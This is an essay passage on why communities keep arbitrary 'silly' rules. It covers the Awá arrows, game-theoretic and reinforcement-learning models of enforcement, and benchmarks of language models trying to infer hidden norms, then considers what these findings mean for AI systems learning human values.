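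One example comes from ethnographers' work on the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part, including the feathers, keep the arrows warm, and use only dark feathers. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that watched them to learn arrow-making might work out which steps improve the arrow and drop the rest, which would break the Awá's rules. One Awá man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him.

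Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the villagers' mockery of a man's arrows as better evidence of a rule than the uselessness of the steps. But this is only one man, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village, so people may mock his arrows partly because they already think him odd.

In one model of why a group might benefit from silly rules, members depend on one another for enforcement. In each interaction, an outsider may break a rule, with one member as the potential victim and another as a bystander. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher, someone who always acts against violations. The victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 if he breaks it, but a silly rule doesn't affect her either way. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction to show that they would punish.

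Any member can leave the group and receive nothing from then on. Ignoring the cost, she should stay if more than half of the members are punishers, but she has to estimate the proportion from what she sees. Suppose she estimates 60%. If that estimate is equivalent to having met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, meeting one more non-punisher lowers it only to 59%. If it is equivalent to only two meetings, the same event lowers it to 40%, and she may leave a group she should have stayed in.

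She could learn more from additional important interactions, but she might lose by them. She learns just as much about the bystanders from silly interactions, without any risk. The model adds these to the important interactions, so if nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, she gets ten chances to learn for every important interaction.

If punishers lose nothing by punishing, the advantage of silly rules is easy to prove. Let d be the proportion of interactions that involve silly rules, and suppose an agent takes part in 1/√(1 − d) interactions before deciding whether to stay in the group. If d is 0.9999, she takes part in 100 interactions, and the expected number of important ones is 0.01. As d approaches 1, she learns the proportion of punishers almost exactly while risking almost nothing.

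For the case where punishing has a cost, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members in three situations.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' confidence in their estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | High | Groups shrink and collapse more often |
| Unfounded doubt | 60% | Low | Groups keep more members, if punishing is cheap |
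| Real decline | 40% | Low | Groups collapse sooner, if punishing is cheap |

In the last situation, an early collapse is good for members because they would lose more than they gained by staying. In the second situation, about 75% of the groups where nine in ten interactions were silly were still active after 250 important interactions per member. They had about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized.

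This works only if punishing lowers the punisher's payoff very little. If she loses 0.02 per interaction and nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, she loses 0.2 for every important interaction, but she can expect to gain only 0.1 from it even when 60% of members are punishers. The model also leaves out the burden of following a rule. That burden is heavy for Awá men, and there might be quicker ways for them to find out who enforces the rules.

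The argument also depends on the same people enforcing both kinds of rule. A relative who frowns when someone doesn't tap a jar may do nothing about a theft, in which case her frown is little evidence of how safe the family's property is. Even if silly rules help a group, the model doesn't explain how they arise, because every simulated group starts with its rules in place.

### Practice in enforcing rules

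In the 2018 model, members already know the rules and how to enforce them. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that had to learn both through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things and comes to repeat whatever brings reward.

The agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. When other agents punished anyone who ate it, the penalty came sooner, and agents got better at avoiding the berry. The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The taboo deprived the agents of good food, yet their overall returns rose.

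Köster and colleagues explain that the extra taboo gave the agents more practice in enforcement. An agent can learn from punishment to obey a taboo only once others have learned to punish, and more taboos give them more chances to learn that. Similarly, people in a fire drill learn to leave a building quickly although nothing is burning. They also find out whether their neighbours will come out, which is closer to the benefit in the 2018 model.

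Practice matters most to beginners, so it could help explain why children benefit from growing up among many small rules, but it explains less well why experienced adults keep them. The simulation shows that a pointless rule can help agents learn, but it doesn't show that a group would invent one on its own, because the researchers chose the taboos and rewards themselves.

Avoiding the harmless berry does not show that an agent values the taboo. Punishment taught the agents to comply, and an observer who saw only compliant agents could easily and wrongly conclude that they valued the taboo itself.

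### What a person like me does

Köster also worked on a theory that tries to explain norms without rewards. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models a person as something like a language model that has absorbed a culture and acts by completing familiar patterns. When she faces a choice, she in effect asks what a person like her does in a situation like this, and does that. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she becomes more likely to take a banana instead, without having to weigh a penalty.

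In this theory, a behaviour is a norm when people who are mostly strangers to one another customarily approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. Disapproval works largely by informing people of the norm. When someone complains to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns how prime ministers ought to behave, though the complaint doesn't punish the prime minister, who will never hear it.

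Arbitrary rules can persist without any special benefit. People drive on the left where others do, and one driver who tried the right would not persuade the others to switch. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's norms by watching what its members approve and disapprove of.

They consider their theory simpler than theories that need rewards. Whether it is simpler depends on whether one counts the many norms that the language model at its centre has already learned from human writing. They accept that the theory explains less about how culture began, so it is a better account of why an arbitrary rule lasts than of where it came from.

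The theory also suggests that Ana may tap the jar just because that is what one does with a jar, without any belief about lids, fear of her family or fondness for tapping. If someone asked her why, she might make up a plausible reason. A value learner that accepted her answer would record a preference she never had.

In a 2022 commentary on bifocal stance theory, which separates instrumental from ritual copying, Leibo, Köster and other researchers at DeepMind treated ritual copying as a form of norm learning. In their view, a learner in the right surroundings could develop both kinds of copying through ordinary trial and error, without deliberating. This resembles the automatic version of the ritual stance, in which a child copies odd gestures because doing so has gone well before.

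Some simulations suggest that agents can learn a lot from an expert without working out what the expert wants. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero et al., 2026), learners searched a grid for rewards over twenty rounds, with an expert present for the first ten. Some learners favoured moves that brought them closer to the expert, while others raised the value they gave to any move the expert made. Compared with solitary learners, most ended up valuing moves more like the expert did, and those that built a map of the grid ended up with one closer to the expert's. The exception was a learner that followed the expert without building a map, which did badly once the expert had gone.

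This supports the claim that copying can pass on knowledge without any reasoning about minds. It is less clear that copying would pass on a norm, because the expert and the learners were rewarded for the same things and the expert took no unnecessary actions. A learner that copies without asking why also has no obvious way to tell a community's rule from one member's habit.

### Newcomers who copy everyone's quirks

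*Reading the Room* (October 2026) tests whether language models can make that distinction. A newcomer joins two established agents who debate difficult exam questions over three rounds. The agents explain their answers to one another, so the newcomer does better if it can read the others' reasoning. But the established agents follow a hidden norm, such as including a lightning emoji or opening with the invented word "gramblix", and they reply only "No response." if the newcomer's message breaks it.

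The researchers used 48 such norms, mostly concerning symbols, wording and length. The newcomer, a small model with about four billion parameters, mainly watched at first and took part more often as the questions went on.

Even with a record of its last ten debates, a newcomer rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stalled below 30%. Using a much stronger model made little difference to how well it followed the norm. The researchers then added a second model that rewrote the newcomer's messages to suit the community. One version only imitated the transcripts. Others first described the norm in words, compared accepted messages with rejected ones, or estimated what each established agent believed.

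This helped, but unevenly. Plain imitation did best on average, following the norm about 61% of the time. Across all versions, models followed rules about inserting a symbol or phrase 61% of the time, but rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. One combination opened with "gramblix" in 62% of its messages when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" in fewer than 2% when that was the norm. The two rules differ only in the made-up word, so the model can't have been relying on a general understanding of the rule.

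Next, the researchers gave individual established agents quirks, such as using a star or the word "side", which the community did not enforce. Newcomers that followed the norm more often also copied more of the quirks, and many copied the quirks more often than they followed the norm. Versions designed to pay attention to refusals copied somewhat less. In one case, the model correctly identified the lightning emoji as required, but it also listed a star, "side" and the invented word "velmish" as part of the norm.

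Copying everything is reasonable here. "No response" doesn't show a newcomer what was missing, so including every pattern it has seen makes it more likely to get in, much as a child who performs all three actions is sure to make the toy play music. The newcomer could in principle have noticed that an established agent without a given quirk still took full part in the debate, but it had little reason to look for this while copying had no penalty.

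The researchers therefore made copying use up words needed for the answer. They limited answers to 200 words, told the models about the limit, and gave the established agents long-winded quirks, such as starting with a fourteen-line sonnet. A newcomer that wrote the sonnet had little room left for the question or the norm. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and design. The best model for rewriting messages lost more than half its score on both.

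The drop was largest for the combinations that had copied most when copying had no downside, so the researchers infer that the models kept copying. That is the most likely explanation, but the sonnets may also have contributed to the drop by making the real norm harder to find in long transcripts.

*Reading the Room* contrasts this with children, who copied less in the experiment by Keupp and colleagues when an unnecessary action would destroy someone's property. But children who laid out useless token patterns gave up nearly half the stickers they could have won. Their loss is more like the newcomer's, since the copier loses out in both cases, although the children copied less on each turn. The contrast therefore holds for harm to others, which *Reading the Room* did not test, and is much less clear for losses to oneself.

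The experiment also used a small model as the newcomer, one set of questions and artificial norms about the form of a text. An agent that can't count its own uses of a word may fail to follow a norm it understands.

### Learning only from one's own mistakes

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in a setting where the sanction indicates which action broke the norm. A newcomer runs errands in a grid café with 5 to 9 scripted customers, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 arbitrary norms applies, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X for one turn. After 200 turns, the newcomer has to run new errands using what it has learned, and the shortest route always breaks the norm.

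| | Finished the errands without breaking the norm |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human score on each norm | 88.0% |

The human figure covers half of the norms and uses the best person's score on each, so it shows that people can solve the task, not how well they usually do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score when told the norm is more informative, because it shows that the model could follow a rule it often failed to discover.

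The models learned mostly from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others go unpunished. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that customers had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Other customers broke this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but the model changed its mind only when it was penalised itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes. Training a small model on some norms raised its score on unfamiliar ones from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from how others behaved.

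Li and colleagues also tested for copying by giving all the scripted customers an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. They used eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100%, and the model still scored 100% on six of them. This may not contradict the finding that models copy quirks indiscriminately, because the test counted successful errands, and an agent that paused after every step could still have finished in time. The test also covered only norms that the model had already mastered.

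The models' descriptions of the norm are closer to the result in *Reading the Room*. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, often listed four or more rules when there was only one, and 43% of the rules it listed had no basis in the real norm. In one case, it correctly described how customers queued, then added areas to keep out of and a route to the exit. Children also seem quick to see norms where there are none. Inferring too many rules makes some sense, because following an extra one usually just makes a newcomer walk slightly farther, whereas missing the real one brings a penalty.

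### From a community's rules to its members' wishes

In both sets of experiments, the researchers decided beforehand which behaviour was the norm, and nobody in the community had any reason for it. A model could therefore get a perfect score without considering why people follow a rule. The experiments are good tests of whether an agent can fit in, but they don't test whether it understands what anyone values.

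The two abilities can require opposite responses to the same behaviour. Suppose Ana is the only person in her household who taps jars. A guest can ignore the tap, because nobody expects it of him. A machine that helps Ana make breakfast should take it seriously, because she keeps it up without any pressure from others and may enjoy it. *Reading the Room* treats individual quirks as noise, which suits a newcomer who wants to be admitted but not a helper who wants to serve the person with the quirk.

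Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system could make two mistakes if it ignored the difference between silly and important rules. It might expect both kinds to vary equally from place to place, although dress codes can differ for no reason and rules against dangerous driving usually differ for some reason. It might also treat every enforced rule as equally important, and so cut back on all of them equally when following them all became too hard. For example, a robot helping a family escape a fire should let them keep their shoes on, even if the family's rule is to take them off at the door.

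The first warning is sound, but the second needs care. A rule's direct material benefit is a poor guide to how reluctant people would be to give it up. Some Catholics broke with Rome over the form of the Mass, and Leibo and colleagues point out that communities have fought wars over small differences in ritual. An agent that always sacrificed the silly rules first would act well in the fire but would misjudge what mattered to those Catholics. To find out which rules matter most to people, it would have to ask them or see what they have given up to keep those rules.

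Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what happens to a group when many of the agents around it ignore its silly rules, as self-driving cars might ignore the informal customs of the road. Their model suggests that members would see one another enforce rules less often. Building machines that always comply might not fix this, because Ana's family would learn nothing about which of them would object by watching a machine that would tap the lid whether or not anyone objected.
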